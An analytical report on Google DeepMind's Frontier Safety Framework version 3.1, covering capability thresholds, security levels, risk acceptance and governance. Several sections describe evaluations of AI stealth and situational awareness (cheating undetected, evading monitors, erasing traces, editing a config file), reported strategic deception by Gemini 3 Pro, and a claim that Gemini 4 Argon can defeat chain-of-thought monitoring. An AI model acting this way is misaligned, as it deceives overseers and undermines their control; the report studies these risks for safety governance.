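# Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Version 3.1 (April 2026)

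## The framework before April 2026

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google's published set of rules for finding out whether its most capable AI models could help cause severe harm, and for deciding what to do if they could. Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that builds the Gemini models, published the first version in 2024 and has revised it three times since. The rules cover only severe risks, such as help with a chemical weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. Other Google policies cover lesser harms.

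AI companies began voluntarily publishing frontier safety policies in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025. Google published its own on 17 May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented it as preparation for risks still "beyond the reach of present-day models".

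### How the framework works: the cyber threshold

The framework is based on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are capability thresholds at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to a severe harm, then defines the CCL as the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. Cyber attacks are the best example, because Gemini models have come close enough to a CCL in this area to trigger the framework's warnings.

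Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which was in force until April 2026, has a single cyber CCL. A model reaches it when it gives attackers enough extra help ("uplift") with high-impact cyber attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. That wording leaves much to judgement. To make it more concrete, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) examines at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous fifteen years, including ransomware, state espionage and self-spreading worms. One or two experts per case estimated the cost of each phase of the attack, from reconnaissance to the final action on the target, and Google DeepMind's researchers estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. In practice, the cyber CCL therefore concerns how much AI reduces the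 cost of a serious attack.

Nobody can measure that directly in a model before release. Google DeepMind therefore relies on early warning evaluations, which test a dangerous capability to show how close a model is to a CCL. For cyber, these are hacking challenges. Each evaluation has an alert threshold, set somewhat short of the CCL, which should flag that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. The gap is a safety buffer, and if progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the threshold. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google must examine how near it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan, but crossing the threshold does not block a release.

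Most response plans centre on two kinds of mitigation. Deployment mitigations limit what people can get out of a model on Google's own service by training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, suspending accounts, verifying users, and finding and patching jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards). Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals and run the model unmonitored, so deployment mitigations do little after a theft. For a model at the cyber CCL, Google must also produce a safety case, a written argument that can be assessed and that shows how Google has reduced the severe risks tied to the CCL to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must find the argument adequate before external release.

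For the strength of its security, Google borrows a scale from the policy research organisation RAND. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, catalogued 38 ways of stealing model weights, and defined five security levels by the attacker that each should be able to stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: most professional hackers, when they attack opportunistically or with moderate effort.
- Level 3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
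- Level 4: most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups.
- Level 5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Google adopts the goals of these levels without binding itself to the particular measures that RAND lists under each.

For the cyber CCL, Google DeepMind recommends level 2. It grants that well-resourced states might want such a model, but argues that automated cyber defence and social adaptation would blunt the effect of a theft, so the benefit of stronger security would probably not outweigh the harm to innovation. This is debatable, because level 2 does not protect against insiders, which RAND counts among the biggest risks for a system at that level, or against a state that makes a serious effort. It would therefore probably not stop the states Google has in mind. However, level 2 is a minimum, and Google adds that its actual security may commonly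 exceed it.

### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covered four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development (building and improving AI models). The autonomy threshold described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google had its own scale of security levels, from 0 to 4, and a scale of deployment levels, from 0 to 3, but had not yet decided which levels each critical capability level (CCL) required. It aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and computing power, and after every three months of fine-tuning.

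Version 2.0 followed on 4 February 2025, the week before an international AI summit in Paris, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommended a security level, now on RAND's scale, for every misuse CCL and required a safety case for each. It expanded the biosecurity domain to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and added a section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system purposefully undermines human control. It also removed autonomy as a domain. Google explained in a footnote that the new section covered most of the advanced risk, and that the misuse of autonomous models called for no heightened deployment mitigations and no more than level 2 security.

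Version 2.0 set its highest security levels for ML research and development. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the Google DeepMind blog post that announced this version, explains that society may struggle to adapt to the pace of AI development if models that can speed up or automate it spread without control. Google also wrote in version 2.0 that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Version 3.0 dropped that sentence but kept the underlying argument that some mitigations do society little good unless the whole industry applies them.

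Google DeepMind published Version 3.0 on 22 September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a CCL for harmful manipulation and extended safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that reach the CCLs for ML research and development. Safety cases had previously applied only to public release. But a model that can do AI research may be dangerous before it is released, because Google would probably use it in its own development work, where a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) could do damage.

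Several thresholds lost their numbers in later versions. In version 2.0, a model reached one of the two cyber CCLs if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by an order of magnitude or more, relative to the AI tools of 2024. Version 3.0 has only the "severe scale" wording. For the acceleration of AI research, version 1.0 gave the example of a threefold improvement in the pace of algorithmic progress, and version 2.0 that of a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress. In version 3.0, the threshold is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Flynn and colleagues describe the new definitions as sharper because they single out the threats that warrant the most rigorous treatment. Harm is the real concern, and a cost reduction is only a proxy for it, but an outsider could argue with Google about a factor of ten much more easily than about "additional expected harm".

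Later versions also weakened and then dropped the language on pausing development or deployment. In version 1.0, Google said that if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before mitigations were ready, it would put further deployment or development on hold or add further protocols. In version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" a hold. Version 3.0 has no such sentence and relies instead on its criteria for acceptable risk.

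The table sets out the CCLs of version 3.0 with the security level that Google DeepMind recommended for each.

| Domain | CCL in plain words | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Uplift level 1: gives actors with low to medium resources enough help, in the scenarios Google studies, to add expected harm at severe scale | 2 |
| Cyber | Uplift level 1: gives enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | 2 |
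| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Level 1: can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, so as to add expected harm at severe scale | 2 |
| ML research and development | Acceleration level 1: its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | 3 |
| ML research and development | Automation level 1: can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | 4 |

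The level 4 recommendation includes the condition that the frontier AI field as a whole must adopt it. Google recommends level 2 for CBRN because it assumes that the actors who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. For manipulation, Google relies on the harm developing more slowly and on society's ability to defend itself.

The framework covered misalignment in a separate section. This section described two levels of "instrumental reasoning", which concern whether a model has enough situational awareness (the ability to work out and use the details of its own deployment) and enough stealth (the ability to get around oversight) to undermine human control. Google DeepMind called the section "illustrative only" and set no security levels or criteria for acceptable risk in it, so a model could have reached either level without triggering any explicit condition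 on its release. Google treated the CCLs for ML research and development as its more mature way of managing misalignment.

### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro under version 3.0

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro against these thresholds in November 2025 and concluded that the model had reached none of the CCLs. It did pass the alert threshold for cyber, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before.

The cyber evaluation tests four skills that real attacks require: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools, and staying hidden. An outside firm helped Google DeepMind write 50 challenges, of which 12 are "hard", meaning they suit an experienced professional. A typical challenge isolates one bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. The model works in a loop, planning, running commands and scripts, and searching the web. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge, and one success was enough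 to count it as solved.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. It used an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that it could probably have solved them the intended way, and counted both as solved. The results are only roughly comparable with those of the older models because Gemini 3 Pro had extra tools and longer runs.

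A test on which a model scores 11 out of 12 can measure little further improvement. Google had expected this and had commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks, in which the model must, for example, scout a network, exploit one weakness, map what lies behind it and exploit another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish. The finding that it was below the cyber CCL relies heavily on this result, which is less informative than it looks. Google called the results preliminary and did not say how many of the 13 challenges a model would have to complete to count as reaching the CCL. It also published no partial scores, so a model that failed at the last step of every attack would get the same zero as one that failed at the first.

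The CBRN result depends heavily on where the threshold is set. Under version 2.0, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold, and for a time Google could not rule out that it had reached the CCL itself. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model with better scores on some biology benchmarks, did not reach the alert threshold under version 3.0. Google DeepMind attributes this to a framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Its experts found Gemini 3 Pro's answers generally accurate but without the detail and novelty that a poorly resourced attacker would need, and outside testers mostly agreed. Google still kept its CBRN mitigations in place.

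To test manipulation, Google ran a study with 610 participants, some of whom talked to a chatbot while others read flashcards with arguments on the same topic. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but no more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. To test ML research, Google used five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems that take people several hours each. The model's average score was substantially below the alert threshold.

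In February 2026 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) again reports that the model reached no CCL but crossed the cyber alert threshold. The model was stronger in cyber than Gemini 3 Pro, but the card gives no cyber scores, so readers cannot tell whether the model completed any of the 13 simulated attacks. Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation for each answer, did not raise its cyber capability.

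On RE-Bench, the average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27, where 1 is the score of a human-written reference solution. In one task, the model cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google still placed the average below its alert threshold, but did not publish the threshold's value. It had earlier argued that a model is unlikely to speed up AI progress much as long as its RE-Bench performance "remains low". The tasks cover only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a high score need not mean that the CCL is near. But an average above the human reference is hard to describe as low, so by this point the results were no longer very reassuring.

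The misalignment tests consist of four stealth challenges and eleven situational awareness challenges. In one stealth challenge, the model plays a customer support agent who must resolve as many tickets as possible while following a set of rules. Breaking the rules is faster, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so a model scores best by working out when it can cheat undetected. In a situational awareness challenge called "Max Tokens", a configuration file limits the model to outputs too short for its task, and the model can succeed only if it notices the limit and edits the file. According to Google's threat modelling, a model would need basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions.

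An earlier, similar version of Gemini 3 Pro solved one of the four stealth challenges and three of the eleven on situational awareness. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm in a model with such weak scores. Its researchers also found transcripts in which the model clearly recognised that it was in an artificial environment. A model that detects that it is being evaluated could underperform on purpose, but the researchers searched for examples of this and found none.

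Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well on stealth. On situational awareness, it succeeded almost every time at three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, including "Max Tokens". Google DeepMind judged it to be below the alert threshold because its results on the other challenges were inconsistent.

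## April 2026: new thresholds and a higher security level

Google published version 3.1 on 17 April 2026 without a separate announcement. A researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance, observes in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, writing in a personal capacity, that every earlier version came with a press release. Google DeepMind added version 3.1 to the list on its frontier safety page and put a two-sentence note in the blog post that Flynn and colleagues had written for version 3.0. The note mentions a new, lower kind of threshold and a fuller account of the risk process, but not the stricter security level or the merger of two risk domains. Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

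### Tracked Capability Levels

The new thresholds are Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs). A model reaches a TCL when, without mitigations, it may pose a heightened risk of harm that is significant but not severe. Under version 3.0, Google treated the risk from any model below the CCLs as acceptable. Under version 3.1, if a model reaches a TCL, Google must assess the residual risk after mitigations and find it acceptable before release. The model does not need a safety case, and Google DeepMind applies the rest of the process "proportionately".

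TCLs differ from alert thresholds, which version 3.1 keeps. A model that reaches an alert threshold may soon reach a CCL, whereas a TCL marks a smaller danger that already exists. A model that could help someone carry out a small chemical attack may have reached the CBRN TCL even if no Gemini model comes near the CCL for years. Google sets alert thresholds only for CCLs, though its early warning evaluations are supposed to measure how close a model is to both TCLs and CCLs.

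Google defined two TCLs, one for CBRN and one for stealth and situational awareness. Cyber and harmful manipulation have none, although Google may add more as its threat modelling develops. Google does not explain why it left out cyber, where the omission is most noticeable because Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both crossed the alert threshold. A model that close to enabling severe harm can probably already enable significant harm, so a cyber TCL might have applied to Google's best models as soon as it took effect.

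The CBRN TCL differs from the CBRN CCL mainly in the severity of harm. Both concern models that help actors with low to medium resources in the scenarios Google studies. At the CCL, this help adds expected harm at severe scale, while at the TCL it creates a material risk of attacks that could do "significant but not severe" harm. Google doesn't define "significant" or "severe" by a number of deaths or injuries or a sum of money, and the GovAI researcher asks that future versions explain the difference.

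Whether a harm is "severe" or only "significant" matters in practice, because a model at the CCL needs a safety case and a recommended level of security, while a model at the TCL needs neither. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, had the same difficulty defining severe harm when they reviewed one of Google DeepMind's safety arguments. The company's researchers had elsewhere defined severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and had left it to society to decide which harms qualify. That definition doesn't distinguish "severe" from "significant", so the reviewers chose their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. By that standard, a nerve agent attack that killed twenty people would count towards the TCL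 and one that killed two thousand towards the CCL. Estimates of such harms are too uncertain to justify a precise cut-off, but a rough range like this one would be enough for an outsider to check Google's judgement.

Although its upper limit is unclear, the TCL could cover models such as Gemini 3 Pro, which triggered no CBRN warning under version 3.0. The GovAI researcher calls the earlier layer of risk management good practice and recommends it to other companies. Google has since assessed at least one model against TCLs. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes separate TCL assessments for CBRN and for loss of control.

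### Misalignment joins ML research and development

The TCL for stealth and situational awareness largely reuses an old threshold, but reaching it now has new consequences. Version 3.0 had two illustrative levels for misalignment, and the TCL repeats the definition of the lower one, Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, almost word for word. (Situational awareness is now the ability to "discover", rather than "work out", relevant details of the deployment.) A model reaches the TCL when its situational awareness and its ability to get around basic oversight are high enough that, without additional mitigations, Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control.

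Version 3.0 gave only a possible mitigation for this level, an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). Version 3.1 sets an acceptance rule for external release and high-risk internal deployment. High-risk internal deployment means use by Google's own staff for work that could enable severe harm, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. Google also promises periodic assessments of the residual misalignment risk, but does not say how often it will do them. These assessments may consider how inclined the model is to act against its developers' intentions, what it is capable of, and how good Google's defences are. Google will add further safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable without them.

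Version 3.1 removes the upper level, Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, without replacing it. A model would have reached Level 2 once Google could no longer detect or rule out the danger even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its scratchpad. Google had no mitigation for this and listed the problem as future work. Version 3.1 also drops version 3.0's statement that additional mitigations may be warranted once models can reason effectively in ways nobody can monitor. In the change list, Google says it "incorporated" the exploratory misalignment domain into a combined one, but does not mention that Level 2, half of the old scheme, is missing.

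The combined domain is called ML R&D and Misalignment. The GovAI researcher presumes that Google merged the two because they involve similar threats and mitigations. Google had already linked the two domains in version 3.0, and version 3.1 adds successive levels of misalignment risk. Misalignment risks may begin to arise above the TCL, and may become severe at the CCLs for accelerating and automating AI research, whose definitions have not changed.

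There is a good case that this is a firmer commitment than before, because Google replaced two thresholds that did not bind it with one that does. Level 2 came with no mitigation, so Google does not seem to have given up a safeguard. If monitoring stopped working, an honest periodic assessment of Google's defences should reveal it.

The case against the merger is that doing AI research and hiding one's intentions are different abilities. A model might learn to keep its plans out of its written reasoning long before it could replace a team of researchers. Under version 3.1, this model would reach only the TCL, which requires no safety case. The only safeguard Google names for internal use at this level is chain-of-thought monitoring, which the model could already evade. Gemini 4 Argon can already often defeat such monitoring when it has reason to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks,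 according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

The binding rule at the lower level is probably more useful today than the two illustrative levels were. But a threshold can be useful even when nobody knows how to respond once it is reached, because setting one makes a company decide in advance when it will stop relying on a particular defence. Google could have kept Level 2 as an illustrative level above the new TCL with little downside.

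### Testing for stealth and situational awareness

The GovAI researcher also objects that the definition of the stealth TCL is "notably vague". It does not make clear which evaluations would show that a model has reached the threshold. The researcher considers this arguably the most important TCL to get right.

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published five tests for stealth and eleven for situational awareness, and Google ran a similar set on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one stealth test, the model has to spot an opportunity for subversion, act on it, and delete or alter the traces without being detected. In another, it has to phrase prohibited content so that an active monitoring system misses it. The other three stealth tests concern long-term strategic rule-breaking, patterns in oversight, and sabotage of a human's decisions. In nine of the situational awareness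 tests, the model must work out that it has to change a configuration file to finish its task. The remaining two involve repairing a broken tool or finding information in logs.

Phuong and colleagues used the results in a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was an inability argument, which tries to show that a model could not cause severe harm even if it wanted to, so that nobody has to prove its intentions are good. The argument concerns scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developers did not intend, by a model that Google uses internally. It has three steps:

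- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness. Ordinary oversight, the authors argue, has historically stopped all but the most skilled human saboteurs.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tests and failed the situational awareness tests.
- Since a scheming model needs both abilities, lacking either one is enough to make it safe in this respect.

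Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing this argument, with little involvement from Google DeepMind. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's bias towards its own product. For each claim, they asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not match the stealth of top humans on these tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that matters in real use. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness.

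Much of the weakness comes from the fact that a model could fail the tests for reasons other than inability. Barrett and colleagues consider the tests on covering tracks and evading a monitor the most informative, because a model capable of stealth should do well on them. A model could fail the rule-breaking test simply because it plans badly. The situational awareness tests are so alike that the reviewers don't count them as eleven separate pieces of evidence, and a model that uses tools poorly could fail them despite knowing a good deal about its situation. In real use, the model's prompt, memory or retrieved documents could supply the relevant facts, so it might not have to discover them. The model could also underperform on purpose, in which case its scores would be only a lower bound on its ability.

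The reviewers also dispute that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, which is below the reviewers' $1 billion mark for severe harm. Both were accidents that involved no concealment, but the CrowdStrike crash shows that ordinary oversight can miss a change that does severe damage. A saboteur with the right access would need only one harmful change that looks like a mistake.

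The reviewers attribute the gaps they found more to the state of the field than to any failing specific to Google, and they praise Google DeepMind for publishing an argument explicit enough to criticise.

The tests answer part of the GovAI objection by showing that researchers can turn stealth and situational awareness into concrete tasks with scores, but they do not establish where the threshold lies. Phuong and colleagues were concerned with severe harm, so they asked whether a model had the stealth of a top human. The TCL concerns significant harm and requires only enough stealth to get around basic oversight. A model could therefore reach the TCL while falling well short of a top human, so the old pass marks would be too high for the TCL. The reviewers also describe the pass rate for situational awareness as arbitrary.

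Google does not tie the tests to the TCL in version 3.1. It says early warning evaluations will measure how close a model is to a TCL, but it doesn't name any evaluations or set a score. It cites the paper by Phuong and colleagues only in a glossary footnote on safety cases, and a TCL does not require a safety case. The tests are still the obvious candidates because Google used them for the almost identical level in version 3.0.

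The phrase "cannot rule out" makes the choice of evidence important because, read literally, it puts the burden of proof on Google. A model reaches the TCL unless there is good evidence that it is incapable. If Barrett and colleagues are right that failures on these tests are only weak evidence of incapability in real use, then a model could fail most of them and Google still could not rule the danger out. The definition allows a strict reader to conclude that capable models should count as having reached the TCL by default, but it also allows a lenient reader to accept a few low scores as enough to rule the danger out.

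### Security Level 2+

Version 3.1 also raises the recommended security level for all three misuse CCLs from RAND's Security Level 2 to Google's own Security Level 2+. The levels for the ML R&D CCLs stay the same.

| Threshold | Recommended in version 3.0 | Recommended in version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN CCL | 2 | 2+ |
| Cyber CCL | 2 | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation CCL | 2 | 2+ |
| ML R&D acceleration CCL | 3 | 3 |
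| ML R&D automation CCL | 4 | 4 |
| CBRN TCL | No such threshold | None stated |
| Stealth and situational awareness TCL | None (as Instrumental Reasoning Level 1) | None stated |

Level 2+ takes RAND's Level 2 as its base and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples include dedicated insider risk teams, background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access, and sandboxes for processing untrusted inputs. Google also lists red-teaming that imitates well-resourced adversaries, a threat-hunting team that can respond at any hour, and a review of training data for signs of tampering. The data review fits with the security mitigations now aiming to prevent unauthorised modification of the weights as well as theft, a change that the change list omits.

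This partly fixes the most obvious flaw in the old recommendation, that Level 2 does not protect against insiders. The GovAI researcher welcomes it for that reason and describes Google as committing to a higher standard. "Committing" is too strong, because the level is still only a recommendation and the additional measures "may include" the examples, so Google could leave out any one of them and still claim Level 2+.

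It is also unclear how much of Level 2+ is new in practice. Google lists background checks among the additional measures, but elsewhere in version 3.1 it counts them among its baseline controls. It does so in a new passage about staff who might misuse a model rather than steal it, where it concludes that its existing controls are enough.

RAND's Level 3 is meant to stop roughly this group of insiders and well-resourced criminals, but Google does not recommend it here. In a footnote on the acceleration CCL, Google says that Level 3 may include everything in Level 2+ plus measures to prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure and stop data from leaving. One difference is therefore how the levels deal with insiders. Google's examples for Level 2+ include vetting staff and watching for suspicious behaviour. At Level 3, the company would also try to ensure that no employee, even a dishonest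 one, could access the weights alone.

Google's reasons for not going to Level 3 are essentially the ones it gave for Level 2. For cyber and manipulation, it still counts on society to adapt and wants to avoid hindering innovation. For CBRN, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. This is its weakest argument, because a disgruntled employee or a criminal group could steal the weights and publish them, and an attacker with few resources could then download them. Google itself writes that a leak of such a model could be highly damaging.

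Google states no security level for the CBRN TCL. Its acceptance rule for misuse covers both TCLs and CCLs, and calls for either security at "the recommended security level stated below" or a judgement that the existing security is adequate. With no level stated, only the judgement applies to the CBRN TCL. This may be a drafting slip, because the rule for the stealth TCL mentions no recommended level and calls only for adequate security. As written, a model could reach the CBRN TCL with no specified minimum security for its weights.

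## April 2026: how Google decides whether a risk is acceptable

In version 3.1, Google divides the path to a release into five steps: risk identification, inherent risk assessment, risk mitigation, residual risk assessment and risk acceptance. Inherent risk is the risk a model poses before mitigations, and residual risk is what remains after them. Version 3.0 included most of this work but described it more loosely and did not separate the two kinds of risk.

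### A model at the cyber threshold

Suppose that Google trains a new Gemini model, and that the model is capable enough to reach the cyber CCL.

Google does most of its risk identification before anyone tests the model. It looks at what its models can do, outside research and its internal lists of risks to work out which harms could be significant or severe. For cyber, this produces the CCL and the attack scenarios that Google tests for. Google DeepMind does not mention a separate document for each model at this step, or say who approves the choice of scenarios.

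Google uses the inherent risk assessment to establish whether the model has reached the CCL and, if not, how close it is. A new frontier model needs a critical capability assessment before its first external release, and the main evidence comes from early warning evaluations, in this case the hacking challenges. Google tries to give the model the tools and computing power that real users would add, because a model tested without them could look safer than the systems people later build with it. Google may also use outside tests and what it has learned from incidents. If a model is below every threshold, Google accepts the risk and the process stops. Google does not say who has to sign off on the assessment's finding.

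At the mitigation step, Google draws up a response plan and builds the safeguards. In a passage new to version 3.1, Google says it may choose the specific mitigations only when a model reaches the threshold, because it cannot always foresee what future models will need. Waiting is reasonable for the details, but a plan made after the model has reached the threshold does not fit well with the "proactive mitigation plans" that Google lists among the core components of any safety framework. Google does not say who approves the response plan.

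For the residual risk assessment, testers attack the model with its safeguards switched on. If the model refuses harmful requests and testers rarely jailbreak it, Google can argue that attackers are unlikely to do better. Google may also consider how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and whether the model could become more capable after the assessment. Security staff run penetration tests, in which they try to break into Google's own systems, to check how well the model's weights are protected. Because the model is at a CCL, Google also writes a safety case to supplement the assessment.

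Finally, the "appropriate governance function" decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. For external release, the safeguards must have reduced the risk of harm to an acceptable level, and the security of the weights must either reach the recommended level (Security Level 2+ for cyber) or be adequate in Google's judgement. To continue training the model or using it internally, Google needs to meet only the security condition. After release, any material update to the safety case goes back to the governance function.

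Google will approve the safeguards if the evidence suggests that the increase in the likelihood of harm "has been reduced to an acceptable level", but it does not define "acceptable", so the test is nearly circular. Google says that mitigations should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation", and admits that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. Two honest reviewers could therefore reach opposite decisions on the same safety case.

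A model at a TCL follows the same route without a safety case. For the stealth and situational awareness TCL, Google can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. For a model at a CCL for ML research and development, the governance function must approve high-risk internal use as well as external release. In this domain, Google may also judge capability by how much its models have sped up its own research, because it does not expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into such research than it does.

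### Comparisons with other companies' models

Both conditions let Google take other companies into account. If rivals' public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk. It may also judge a model's security adequate, even below the recommended level, if comparable models have similar security. Google can also waive the recommended level if it thinks the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. All of this was in version 3.0 too, but version 3.1 adds "mitigations already in place" as a basis for judging security adequate.

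The case for this reasoning is that safeguards help only if they change what an attacker can do. If Gemini refuses to write an exploit and a rival's equally capable model writes it, the attacker loses only a few minutes. The refusal also frustrates defenders who wanted the exploit to test their own systems. Google calls for the whole industry to adopt such mitigations for the same reason.

The objection is that companies can use each other's weak safeguards to justify their own. Suppose one company releases a model with strong cyber capabilities and weak safeguards. A competitor relaxes its own safeguards because the first model is already available, and a third company can then cite both models to do the same. If the first company later considers tightening its safeguards, it can argue that this would achieve little because the other two models are now just as easy to misuse. Each decision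 looks sensible on its own, but the companies end up with weaker safeguards than any of them might have chosen for the whole industry. The reasoning also depends on the rival's model staying as it is, although its developer could patch or withdraw it.

The comparison is harder to defend for security. A rival's poor security does no harm until someone steals its model's weights. If nobody has, a theft from Google would put a dangerous model into criminal hands for the first time. The argument from marginal risk works only when the weights of a comparable model are already in circulation, but Google's rule compares levels of security regardless of whether they are.

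For ML research and development, Google does not list competitors' models among the factors for judging safeguards. This makes sense, because a misaligned model working inside Google is no less dangerous when competitors have one too. The security comparison still applies in this domain.

The marginal risk argument is reasonable for a single release but risky as a standing rule. Google could reduce the danger by announcing each time it uses a rival's weaker safeguards to justify a release, so that outsiders could at least see standards falling. Version 3.1 does not commit Google to doing this.

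### Changes that the change list does not itemise

The change list has one line on the risk process: "Included more detail on our risk management process." The text has several substantive changes from version 3.0.

| Subject | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the risk at a CCL | Acceptable "if, for example," certain conditions hold | Acceptable "if" they hold | Stricter |
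| Internal use that needs approval (ML R&D) | "Large scale" | "High-risk" | Mixed |
| Reassessing a new version of a model | After meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance | Only if the gain could also undermine the earlier justification for accepting the risk | Looser |
| First external release | Needs a risk assessment | A low-risk release may skip the full assessment | Looser |
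| Response when a model crosses an alert threshold but is far from the CCL | May add further capability assessments | May move the alert threshold | Looser |
| The framework itself | "Updated" at least once a year | "Reviewed" at least once a year | Looser |
| What Google believes the process achieves | Will "reliably prevent" unsafe deployment | Will "prevent" it | More modest |

Removing "for example" is the most important of the changes that make the framework stricter. Under version 3.0, the conditions were only examples, so Google could have accepted a risk on grounds it had never published. Under version 3.1, Google has to meet the conditions as written, although "otherwise assess" still leaves it a lot of room on security.

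The change to "high-risk" internal use is probably an improvement too. A small team that lets a model automate AI research might not have counted as large scale, but this can be more dangerous than thousands of employees asking a chatbot to summarise documents. But Google decides which uses are high-risk, and a misaligned model could also do damage through routine work that nobody had labelled high-risk.

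Under the new rule on reassessment, Google does not have to do a full assessment when an update makes a model better at, say, translation. But Google has to judge whether a gain matters for safety before it runs the tests designed to find out. It says it "may" run lighter versions of the early warning evaluations first. Always doing so would largely solve this problem. Google compares each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so small gains that add up over several versions should not go unassessed.

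The exemption for low-risk releases covers small, private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. The governance function must find the release acceptable even assuming that the model has reached a threshold, with a safety case if that threshold is a CCL. Some exemption is sensible because outside testers need access to a model to test it. Version 2.0 required approval of the safety case only for public releases without significant restrictions, so version 3.0 was stricter on limited releases than either 2.0 or 3.1.

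The change to alert thresholds is more worrying. Version 3.0 already allowed Google DeepMind to move a threshold if progress sped up. Version 3.1 also allows this after a model has crossed the threshold, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but a company under pressure to release a model will also be tempted to decide that its test was too easy. Google does not promise to publish the old and new thresholds.

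### Governance and outside review

In the one-paragraph governance section, Google describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive". It says that it has allocated responsibilities at all levels of the organisation and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures, but it does not name any person or committee there.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI researcher's post, calls this section thin. The researcher points out that Google doesn't say who is responsible for each decision, how staff escalate a concern, whether anyone can stop a release, or how the company settles internal disputes. These omissions matter because many of the rules end in a judgement by the "appropriate governance function". Approval from a committee whose members are also responsible for shipping the model on time would mean much less than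 approval from a body with its own authority to refuse.

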